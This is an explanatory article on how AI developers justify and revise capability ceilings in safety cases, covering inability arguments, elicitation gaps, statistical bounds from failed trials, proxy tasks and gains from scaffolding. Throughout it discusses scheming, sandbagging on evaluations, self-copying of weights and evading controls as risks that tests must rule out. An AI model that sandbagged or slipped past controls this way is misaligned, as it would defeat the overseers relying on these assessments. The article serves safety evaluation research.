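# How capability ceilings in AI safety arguments are justified and revised

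## What is a capability ceiling, and why do safety arguments rest on one?

A capability ceiling is a claim that an AI system, with certain tools and over a certain period, cannot do a particular task more often than a stated rate. The companies that build the most advanced AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, make such claims when they explain why a new model is safe enough to release or to use internally. Most of these models are large language models, which write text and computer code and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

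One common ceiling is that a model cannot copy its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) off the company's servers. If this holds, the model runs only on machines that staff can watch and switch off.

Another ceiling is that a model cannot carry a plan beyond a certain number of steps without a mistake that ruins the plan or exposes it. Evaluators seldom count steps and usually measure a time horizon instead. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In its *2025 pilot risk report*, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex sabotage while avoiding detection. It drew "significant reassurance" from this but did not think it enough by itself. A ceiling on long plans does not rule out harms that take only a few actions, and Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues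 (2024) warn in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that a short run of actions might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Developers also claim that a model cannot guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A company that can show this can offer the model to the public without relying on its refusals, because a novice who tricks the model into answering still won't get enough help to make a weapon.

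### The full form of the claim

A full statement of the ceiling on self-copying, with invented numbers, might read, "For the next six months, this model will copy its weights to an outside machine in fewer than one in a thousand attempts, given a command line, internet access, ten copies of itself to work with and no human help." This specifies the system, its tools, any human help, the period and the success rate. Developers often leave out some of these details, and readers then make different assumptions about them.

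The model's tools and the success rate used to define a capability ceiling make the most visible difference to whether the ceiling holds. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning software around a model that supplies tools, memory, repeated attempts or other copies of itself. It exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The claim that GPT-4 Turbo can exploit few of these flaws was therefore true in the original test but false with better scaffolding, even though the model had not changed. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, separates the bare model, defined by its weights, from the deployed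 system, which includes the prompts, scaffolding and tools, so a claim about one does not automatically apply to the other.

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that its main claim was under-specified. The reviewers could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory. The claim covered "internal deployment", which could mean deployment to a few research teams or across all of Google, with some 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers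 supplied their own definition (for example, losses above $1 billion, or at least 100 deaths from a single incident). DeepMind also had not explained what would make the argument expire, although AI developers are trying to improve several of the skills that the model must lack for the argument to hold.

For contrast, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a claim with specific values. It covers a system that anyone with a free online account can use. It allows for a year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting, and for further training with over a tenth of the computing power of the original run. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new argument. The tolerated risk of an event that kills 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million per year. This limit applies to the harm, so the developer still has to work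 out what success rate on the dangerous task would keep the harm that rare. Buhl and colleagues offer the claim only as an illustration and do not vouch for the numbers.

### Safety cases and the four kinds of argument

Capability ceilings are used in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to maintain one from the start of a system's development until its retirement. Buhl and colleagues trace their spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that fixed design rules did not make companies think through the safety of their own systems. A safety case requires the developer to do so. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument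 persuades them otherwise, and showing that the developer followed good procedure is not enough. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and some safety engineers think they create false assurance, though most practitioners consider them effective.

The usual way of sorting AI safety arguments comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which illustrates four types by asking how one might show that a robber will not steal a diamond. Inability means the system could not cause the harm even if it, or its user, tried, just as an infant who cannot walk yet could not steal the diamond. Control means the developer's restrictions prevent the harm, as jail stops the robber. Trustworthiness means the system could cause the harm but does not, like a robber who is free and able to steal but doesn't. Deference means relying on an AI adviser with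 a record of sound and honest judgement, as one might take the word of the head of the security service. Later work mostly keeps the scheme in a shorter form, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports agreement in the literature on a hierarchy of inability, control and alignment.

Developers used inability arguments first because they could already make them. Clymer and colleagues rate each argument on three scales, and dangerous-capability tests, the usual support for an inability argument, rate "strong" on two. The tests are practical, since a company could carry them out within a year without fundamental research advances. They can also be strong enough to bring catastrophic risk down to an acceptable level without any other argument, provided there is a large safety margin. This margin is the gap between measured ability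 and the dangerous level, kept to allow for error and later improvement. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has such a margin, but Clymer and colleagues do not entirely rule out that new scaffolding might one day make a weak model dangerous.

Inability arguments are rated "weak" on the remaining scale, scalability. To be rated "moderate", an argument must still work for systems that could automate half of all cognitive tasks, by economic value, in a large economy. Clymer and colleagues think a system that useful would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to keep itself running and spread. So the inability argument stops working at about the point where systems become most valuable. This was not yet a problem in 2024, when Balesni and colleagues described the best publicly known agents as capable of tasks that take a person up to 30 minutes, and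 observed that developers were relying mainly on inability.

Developers still rely on capability ceilings when they move on to other safety arguments. A control argument needs the claim that the system cannot get around the controls. In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute expects arguments for more capable systems to keep relying on some claims of inability, even as confidence in those claims falls. Arguments about a model's character rely on them too. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic assesses the model's alignment and then separately claims that the model is unable to undermine that assessment, partly because of its limited reliability on complex tasks. The evidence about the model's behaviour therefore still depends on a ceiling on its ability to carry out long plans.

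### Ability, inclination and surroundings

Balesni and colleagues write the risk from a scheming AI as a product:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it will scheme)

No factor can exceed 1, so the total risk can't exceed the smallest factor. If there is only a one in a thousand chance that a model is able to scheme, the risk is at most one in a thousand, even if the model would scheme at every opportunity. A ceiling is appealing mainly because the developer does not have to settle what the model is inclined to do. Once the first factor is close to 1, that ceiling is gone and the argument depends on the other two factors. Balesni and colleagues consider the science behind the second factor too immature for a core argument, and they doubt that anyone could put well-calibrated numbers on any of these factors yet. A ceiling can also apply to the last factor,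 where the claim is that a scheming model would still be too weak to do serious damage.

People most often confuse ability with inclination when a model refuses a request. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may still know how. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts refusal training in the same "intrinsic" class as the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. An argument for a capability ceiling needs to distinguish the two, because further training or a clever prompt can remove a refusal and leave the knowledge in place. Evaluators therefore prefer to test a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests.

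A limit can also lie outside the model. A model on a computer with no outside connection cannot copy its weights anywhere, but that limit comes from the network and disappears when someone plugs in a cable. Clymer and colleagues would class it as control, because their inability arguments have to hold even if the model runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. One check is whether the claim would still hold if someone stole the weights, since the thief could run them outside the isolated network. A lack of tools is also a weak basis for claiming inability, because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a highly autonomous system could acquire a tool that its operator never meant it to have. The distinction matters in practice in 2026, as Anthropic has raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk for Claude Fable 5.1 from "very low" to "low", citing disclosures about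 how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

### One success against any number of failures

An evaluator needs to see a model do something only once to show that it can. Barnett and Thiergart call the result a lower bound, because the model can do at least this much. Failures do not give an upper bound in the same way, because the model may have failed for lack of ability or because the evaluators prompted it badly, gave it poor tools or stopped too soon. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing time or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the model did in a test and what it could be brought to do, and there is no accepted way to measure how much of that gap remains.

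Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose evaluators want to rule out a model giving harmful outputs 1% of the time. At that rate, the chance of seeing no harmful output in n independent trials would be 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives this figure and considers it good news because ordinary test suites are larger. For a rate of one in 100,000, the same calculation requires about 300,000 trials.

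Kaur also compares the strength of a clean result and a single failure as evidence, measured by how far each would shift the odds between a model with a given harm rate and one with half that rate. In a test of 520 prompts, with a harm rate of 1%, the clean result is 1.4 times as strong as the single failure. With a rate of one in 100,000, the single failure is about 266 times as strong as the clean result. The catastrophes that safety cases address may well be at the rare end, although Kaur notes that nobody has good base rates for them.

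A run of 299 clean trials bounds the rate for only one way of asking the model, and more trials of the same kind would not show how it responds to others. Kaur stresses that the measured rate depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling as well as on the model. Kaur also finds that a clean result on a rare harm, however many trials it rests on, hardly changes the odds that the model could produce the output under any procedure at all. A ceiling is therefore written out in full, with the tools, the user and the rate fixed, so that evaluators can test it. Without those limits, "the model cannot do this" covers every method anyone might ever try.

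Evaluators looking for a ceiling should therefore prioritize the effort they put into each attempt. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance, and that in a small number of runs people can step in when an agent gets stuck on something irrelevant. Kaur's arithmetic supports this. If a campaign would draw out the harm 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from a safe one, its failure provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from a passive test for a one-in-a-thousand harm.

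How well evaluators must elicit a model's abilities depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities, which is possible in principle. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human evaluator found, or deliberately underperform on the test (sandbagging).

### Where ceilings come from

Most ceilings come from tests. Evaluators can't safely ask a model to build a weapon, so they give it proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. If the model fails these, they argue that it couldn't do the real task either. Developers commonly tie the result to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said that stronger safeguards or a fuller risk assessment are needed. A test is called a rule-out evaluation if failing it counts as evidence that the model is below the threshold.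 Anthropic uses a threshold to state one of its 2026 ceilings, saying that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research and development.

A ceiling can also be based on theory. In an example that Balesni and colleagues call trivial, one can conclude from GPT-2's architecture and training data, without testing, that it cannot process audio, however it is prompted. Dangerous abilities can rarely be ruled out so clearly.

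Forecasts extend a ceiling to times and models that nobody has tested. Barrett and colleagues cite the published summary for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests will also stay below the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart think such assumptions are poorly supported, because the warning signs might appear at the same time as the dangerous ability.

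That leaves expert judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had reached saturation, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show any limit to their ability. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the conclusion rested primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff.

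## How is a ceiling derived from test results?

A test result covers only the tasks in the test. If a model fails a set of hacking exercises, the developer still has to argue that it couldn't help someone attack a power station. That argument has several steps, and developers usually leave most of them unstated. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out the steps for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their template is for developers to fill in and does not describe any particular model.

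### From the harm to the score

The template's top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet measure AI risk reliably against one. They break the claim into narrower sub-claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Each step depends on an assumption, which they record as a "side-claim". They also list defeaters, which are facts or doubts that would remove a claim's support.

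The template first separates conventional cyberattacks from novel ones. Evaluators can list the conventional kinds and test for them, but they can't write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. The developer instead promises to monitor for novel attacks after release, revise the argument if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. So even this argument about inability relies partly on the company noticing trouble and acting on it. Harm might arrive faster than the company can respond, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

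The next step is to model the routes to harm. Each route combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure, and with its help performs as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice". Developers have to test at least the easiest routes, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Skipping the harder routes saves a lot of work, but evaluators need to know which routes are easy for a model, and these may differ from the ones that are easy for people.

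Evaluators then choose proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. A score means little without a human comparison, so evaluators should measure how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges using only internet search. The developer can then set the threshold from those results. The comparison is imperfect because volunteers in a study don't have the motives or the constraints of real attackers.

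In the tests, the model can work alone, work with some human oversight, or help people who attempt the tasks themselves. A skilled attacker might build an agent that does better than the same attacker would by chatting with the model, so one set-up may miss a capability that another reveals. The claim at the bottom of the template is that, in the set-up tested, the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on the flaw-finding challenges. The results can settle this claim directly.

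The argument then goes back up from the score to the model's ability on the proxy tasks, then to real attacks by this route, to all conventional attacks and finally to cyber risk as a whole. The developer has direct evidence only for the score. The higher claims also depend on the side-claims, some of which Goemans and colleagues assume without evidence. One such assumption is that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only main reasons a test might understate a model's ability.

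### Is success on the proxy necessary?

A model's failure on a proxy task rules out the harm only if the model would have to succeed at the proxy to cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, state this condition and the obvious objection that the model may have another route that nobody tested. For example, someone who fails a lock-picking test may still be able to burgle a house through an open window.

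Evaluators often choose proxies by a looser standard. Goemans and colleagues would accept challenges that resemble the steps of a real attack or that strongly predict success at it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that evaluators first check how well a proxy predicts performance on similar but distinct tasks. It suggests requiring an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results. This is a sensible check that the proxy is relevant at all. But it doesn't establish that passing the proxy is necessary for doing the real task, because a proxy could meet the threshold even if many of those who fail it can still do the task.

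Tests that miss some of the ways an agent can complete a task can put its capability ceiling too low, which is more dangerous than putting it too high. One way to estimate a small chance of success is to divide a task into milestones, start the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared this estimate with the results of 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they counted only runs that passed every milestone in order as successful, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one task. When they counted any run that reached the right final answer, it fell outside for seven, and the estimates were consistently too low because agents reached the answer without following the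 prescribed sequence. Højmark and colleagues had picked highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method, and they expect the error to be larger on complex real-world work.

A worse bias appears in a method that has a human expert pick the best of several proposed actions at each step, then lowers the estimated success rate according to how much the expert helped. Even if the expert always accepts the model's first proposal, the formula halves the estimate at every step. A model that needed no help on a ten-step task would get an estimated success rate of about one in 1,000.

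The same problem came up in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* offers two counterexamples to the stealth requirement. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Both incidents resulted from access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary checks, without any skill at hiding. Only the CrowdStrike loss exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm,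 but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that such stealth is necessary.

The reviewers also considered separately whether the tasks measure the right ability, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether the result carries over to deployment. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

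Proxies can also make a model look more able than it is. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) separates genuine solutions to capture-the-flag challenges from shortcuts. On Cybench, a test suite that Goemans and colleagues suggest drawing on, only 62% of the flags recovered by the typical model of the six tested came from genuine solutions. For a ceiling, an inflated score is less worrying than one that is too low, because it makes the developer more cautious. But it means the gap between a score and a threshold is a poor measure of the gap in skill.

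Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify the proxies they use to assess human misuse, provided the evaluators understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify proxies for an AI acting on its own, which might exploit weaknesses in ways no human would, even if it lacks the skill being tested. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend these assumptions, and to stop development when the defence is inadequate.

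### The arithmetic of steps and attempts

Suppose that an attack has five required steps and that the model succeeds at each one 40% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five in one attempt is

0.4⁵ ≈ 0.010,

or about 1%. That looks reassuring, but software can try again cheaply. If 100 attempts are also independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.4⁵)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.64.

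The table shows the same calculation for other success rates.

| Success rate at each step | One attempt completes all five steps | At least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 40% | 1% | 64% |
| 60% | 8% | more than 99.9% |

Modest gains at each step can together take an attack from very unlikely to likely.

In practice evaluators don't know the true rates and have to estimate them from a limited number of trials. Suppose a model attempts the whole attack 30 times and always fails. The highest success rate that fits this result at 95% confidence is the p for which 30 straight failures would still happen 5% of the time:

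(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095.

The upper limit is therefore close to 10% per attempt. A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives almost the same answer by dividing three by the number of trials. Medicine has long faced this problem with complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning that zero observed events does not mean zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. AI evaluators can miss this if they use the textbook error bar, which has zero width when a model gets every question wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other kinds of interval for small tests.

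A 10% limit on the chance of success in one attempt barely limits the chance of success over 100 attempts. If the chance were 9.5% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 1%, evaluators would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

Testing the steps separately takes far fewer trials than testing the whole attack, but it works only if the steps are necessary and independent. Suppose the model fails each of the five steps 30 times. For the whole attack to have a chance of success above about one in 130,000, the model's success rate on at least one step would have to exceed 9.5%. Evaluators can rule that out at the same 95% confidence with these 150 trials.

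The steps of a real attack often depend on a shared cause. Suppose a model completes all five steps if it knows the target's software well, and otherwise fails at the first. Each step still has a 40% success rate, but the chance that the whole attack succeeds is now 40% instead of 1%. Multiplying the rates would understate the risk by a factor of about 40.

Attempts can also share a cause of failure, which usually makes the estimate too high rather than too low. If the model lacks knowledge that the task requires, its hundredth attempt may fail for the same reason as its first, and the true figure would be below 64%. Research on repeated sampling shows a version of this across sets of problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems a model solves at least once keeps growing with the number of attempts, often along a predictable curve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys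 Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the average improves more slowly than the formula above suggests. The formula describes each individual problem, but problems differ in difficulty, and the hardest ones slow the improvement in the average. An average success rate of 1% on 100 tasks could mean a 1% chance on each task, in which case 100 attempts would solve about 63 of them. It could also mean that the model always solves one task and can never solve the other 99, in which case more attempts would not raise the total.

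A different model may not provide an independent attempt either. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* studied 2025 models on hard mathematics problems, and the pooled runs solved 165 of 290. Epoch had sorted the runs into groups, and 140 of those 165 problems were solved by at least two groups.

An agent's chance of finishing also depends on where it restarts after a failure. In the earlier example of five steps, each with a 40% chance of success, an agent with 20 single-step tries has about a 10% chance of finishing if every failure sends it back to the beginning. The chance rises to about 95% if it keeps its place and retries only the step it failed.

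*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a published test. In 2024, two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones in a task related to self-proliferation. The evaluators reported an upper estimate of less than one in 2,700 for the chance of completing the task in a single run. From the same results, the paper calculates how many tries at individual milestones an agent could be allowed while keeping its chance of completing the task at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 tries if each failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures also assume that there is no other route to completing the task, and that the agent's chance of success at each milestone never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The test failures can't confirm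 any of these assumptions. The last one would be false if the agent learned from its mistakes or reached a milestone in a better position than the testers' prepared starting point.

### Upper limits and safety margins

Barnett and Thiergart make a wider claim in their other paper, that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on ability. Besides the elicitation gap, they point out that a model can learn from the material in its context, so one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks during the task. Evaluators may also never think to test the ability that matters. For instance, a language model trained partly on genetic data might notice biological threats that people have missed.

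*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) considers a model that attempts each problem in a set a fixed number of times. The results can give close upper and lower limits on the share of problems the model solves at least half the time. But only the lower limit is useful for the share it could ever solve, or could solve with many more attempts than the test allowed. The model might still have a small chance of solving any problem it failed every time, so the upper limit stays near 100% even when some problems went unsolved.

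This does not rule out every ceiling, since thirty failures still limit the likely success rate of another attempt of the same kind. Barnett and Thiergart's argument is strongest against claims that don't specify the tools and the number of attempts, and against claims about an autonomous AI, where nobody can fix either in advance.

The usual response to the risk that a test understates a model's ability is to leave a large safety margin, so that a model somewhat more able than its score suggests would still be safe. Goemans and colleagues propose this for cases where outsiders may have better tools or training data than the evaluators. It is a good response when the error has a plausible maximum size. A large margin is also why nobody needs an elaborate argument to show that a model that can barely write a working program won't take down a power grid.

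The margin has to be larger than it might appear, though. In the table, a developer that measures a 10% success rate at each step calculates a 0.1% chance of success over 100 attempts. If the developer can tolerate a 1% chance, that looks like a tenfold margin. But if better tools double the success rate at each step, the chance rises to 3%, which is over the limit. Real improvements have been much bigger than a doubling, as with GPT-4 Turbo and its new scaffolding, and later improvements can also use up a margin.

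A margin covers errors in measuring an ability, but the developer still needs a separate argument that it is the right ability to measure. If an attack doesn't require the tested skill, a score of zero is no safer than a score just below the threshold.

The AI Security Institute, which co-wrote the template, limits its use in a similar way. It considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities but says confidence in it should fall as results approach the thresholds. Near a threshold, it matters more whether the tests represent the real risk, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging. Developers will then need further arguments, for example that their safeguards prevent misuse. The institute leaves open where the thresholds should be, so developers can't determine from its statement how close to a threshold results can be before the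 argument is no longer enough.

### Putting a number on the whole argument

The claims in the template are either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that attaching probabilities to them might give a more measured picture. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this with Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. The method first checks that the argument is logically sound, then searches for defeaters (reasons to doubt it), and finally combines the confidence in each part into a figure for the whole argument.

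Barrett and colleagues estimated confidence in a small expanded piece of the template, the claim that a company could detect a novel AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Its seven components are three judgements about how well the evidence supports a claim and four side-claims. They gave the three judgements illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80%, and also assigned values to the side-claims. Multiplying all seven values produced a confidence of about 20%. A more cautious method, which subtracts the doubt about each component from 100%, produced zero.

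Barrett and colleagues then calculated that 95% confidence overall would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, if all were equal. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve for any of these claims. Even 90% confidence in each, which many people would call well supported, gives only 48% overall when multiplied. This part of the argument also includes no test of the model's abilities, so a full inability argument would have to add the proxies, the thresholds and the elicitation, each with its own doubts.

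These low figures are partly a product of the method. It treats every component as necessary and, when it multiplies, as independent, although the same staff and budget might support all three stages of the company's response. More thorough arguments also get lower figures, because writing down another uncertain assumption always lowers the total, even if the argument already relied on it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, say that the absolute figures for higher-level claims mean little and are better used for comparing arguments or finding weak points. Many practitioners are more sceptical. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of quantitative confidence methods and only one had a positive view.

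Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely the template's eight defeaters were to hold, using 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including those for evaluators under pressure choosing tasks the model does badly on (66%) and attackers having better training data than the evaluators (73%). The eighth defeater, a scheming model that resists attempts to bring out its true ability through training, was put at 19%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model can agree and still be wrong. The simulated panel had been better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 public forecasting questions, but this is limited evidence of how well it judges safety arguments. The estimates are more useful for deciding which doubts to work on first than as measures of risk.

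The most promising way to raise confidence in a claim is to support it with evidence from sources that would fail for different reasons. New evidence adds most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false, even given the evidence from the first source. Ten more challenges of the same type add little, because a flaw in the type would affect them all. DeepMind's case had this weakness because its claims about stealth and about situational awareness both rested on the same proxy-testing method. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists this shared reliance as a defeater, since a fault in the method could undermine both claims at once.

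## How far can better tools, prompts and computing time raise a measured ceiling?

A safety margin has to be wider than the elicitation gap, so developers need some idea of how large that gap can get. In published comparisons, it ranges from almost nothing to the difference between solving a third of the tasks and solving nearly all of them. Large gaps mostly appear when the original test limited the model, for instance by stopping its attempts early, and when the model can check its own work while working.

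### What each method does and costs

Evaluators have six main ways to raise performance without training a new model. Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model, for example by adding a few solved problems. Tools give it aids such as a calculator, a web browser or a command line. Scaffolding feeds the result of each action back to the model, keeps notes for it, or hands parts of the job to other copies. Repeated sampling runs the model many times on the same task, which helps only if someone can pick out the right answer. Longer reasoning lets the model write out more intermediate work before it answers. Fine-tuning trains the existing model a little further and, unlike the other methods, changes its weights.

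These methods help with different tasks, which makes it hard to compare them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted their benefits into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computing C gets a certain score, and that one of these methods raises the score. If developers would have needed training computing of C′ to reach the higher score without the method, then

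compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

For example, Toolformer is a fairly small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, a much larger model, on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much computing in training, so the gain from the tools was equivalent to increasing training computing more than 20-fold. The table gives one of Davidson and colleagues' estimates of this gain for each method.

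| Method | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of original training computing) | Running cost (multiple of normal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A few solved examples | over 26 on a set of language tests | none | 5 to 50 |
| Tools | A web browser | over 13 on question answering | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Scaffolding | An agent with memory that learns from its mistakes | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 |
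| Repeated sampling | Picking the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Longer reasoning | Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Fine-tuning | Training to follow instructions | over 3,900 on following instructions | about 0.3% | 1 |

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The computing used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million at the time, so many more people could afford to improve a model than to train one. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety margin, or "safety buffer".

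The individual figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other papers, some of which changed more than one thing at once. Each gain also applies only to particular tests. The instruction training with a gain of over 3,900 produced no gain on many other language tests, so a gain of 20 doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training. The estimates are now mostly of historical interest, because developers have since built several of these methods into their models and products.

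More recent work suggests a limit on how far run-time computing can substitute for training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs roughly 25 times as much run-time computing to perform as well. Performance stops improving beyond a certain amount of run-time computing, and models with more training score higher at any given amount. This is some reason to think that a very weak model will stay weak even with more run-time computing.

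### Simple changes to a hacking agent

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school level. In the original 2023 test, GPT-4 solved 40 of them. Google DeepMind reported in March 2024 that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81, or 29%, and another group reached 72 of 100 that September with specially designed interactive tools. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) then solved 81 of 85, or 95%, with well-known techniques and a few weeks of work.

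The original agent could take only ten actions per challenge and was shown at most its last five actions and 500 characters of each result. Turtayev and colleagues gave it the full history and longer results, and installed the software that the model had been trying to use. They also had the model write out its reasoning before each action and issue commands in a fixed format. The final version had 30 turns, up to five attempts at each challenge, and a plan from o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model.

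The jump from 29% to 95% overstates the effect of these changes, because the tests used different models and somewhat different sets of challenges. The same paper has a fairer comparison, which tested one model, GPT-4o, on the same 85 challenges. With an agent based on the original design, GPT-4o solved 26 challenges in a single attempt each and 43 in up to ten attempts. With the improved agent, and doing its own planning, it solved 79 in up to five attempts. The redesign therefore added at least 36 solved challenges, since the improved agent had half as many attempts.

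No single change accounts for the agent's higher score. When Turtayev and colleagues undid the changes one at a time, the final agent lost between two and eight challenges, and it lost the most when they undid the change to the command format. They also tried Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate scaffold that explores several courses of action at once, but it did no better. The agent occasionally submitted the correct answer for a different challenge, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. That would have inflated the earlier scores too, though perhaps not equally.

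Turtayev and colleagues cite another example, Project Naptime, in which a Google security team redesigned the agent for a set of tests written by Meta. Scores rose from 5% to 100% on one type of software flaw and from 24% to 76% on another.

### Larger computing budgets

Evaluators usually stop an attempt after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Until late 2025 this limit rarely mattered much in hacking tests, because most agents lost track of what they were doing long before they reached it. But *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on work with the security company Irregular, found that models released since November 2025 can productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

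AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used software that summarises the older parts of the record so that the agent can keep working. The agent solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains become steadily more expensive. Costs were still low at the 50-million limit, where an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

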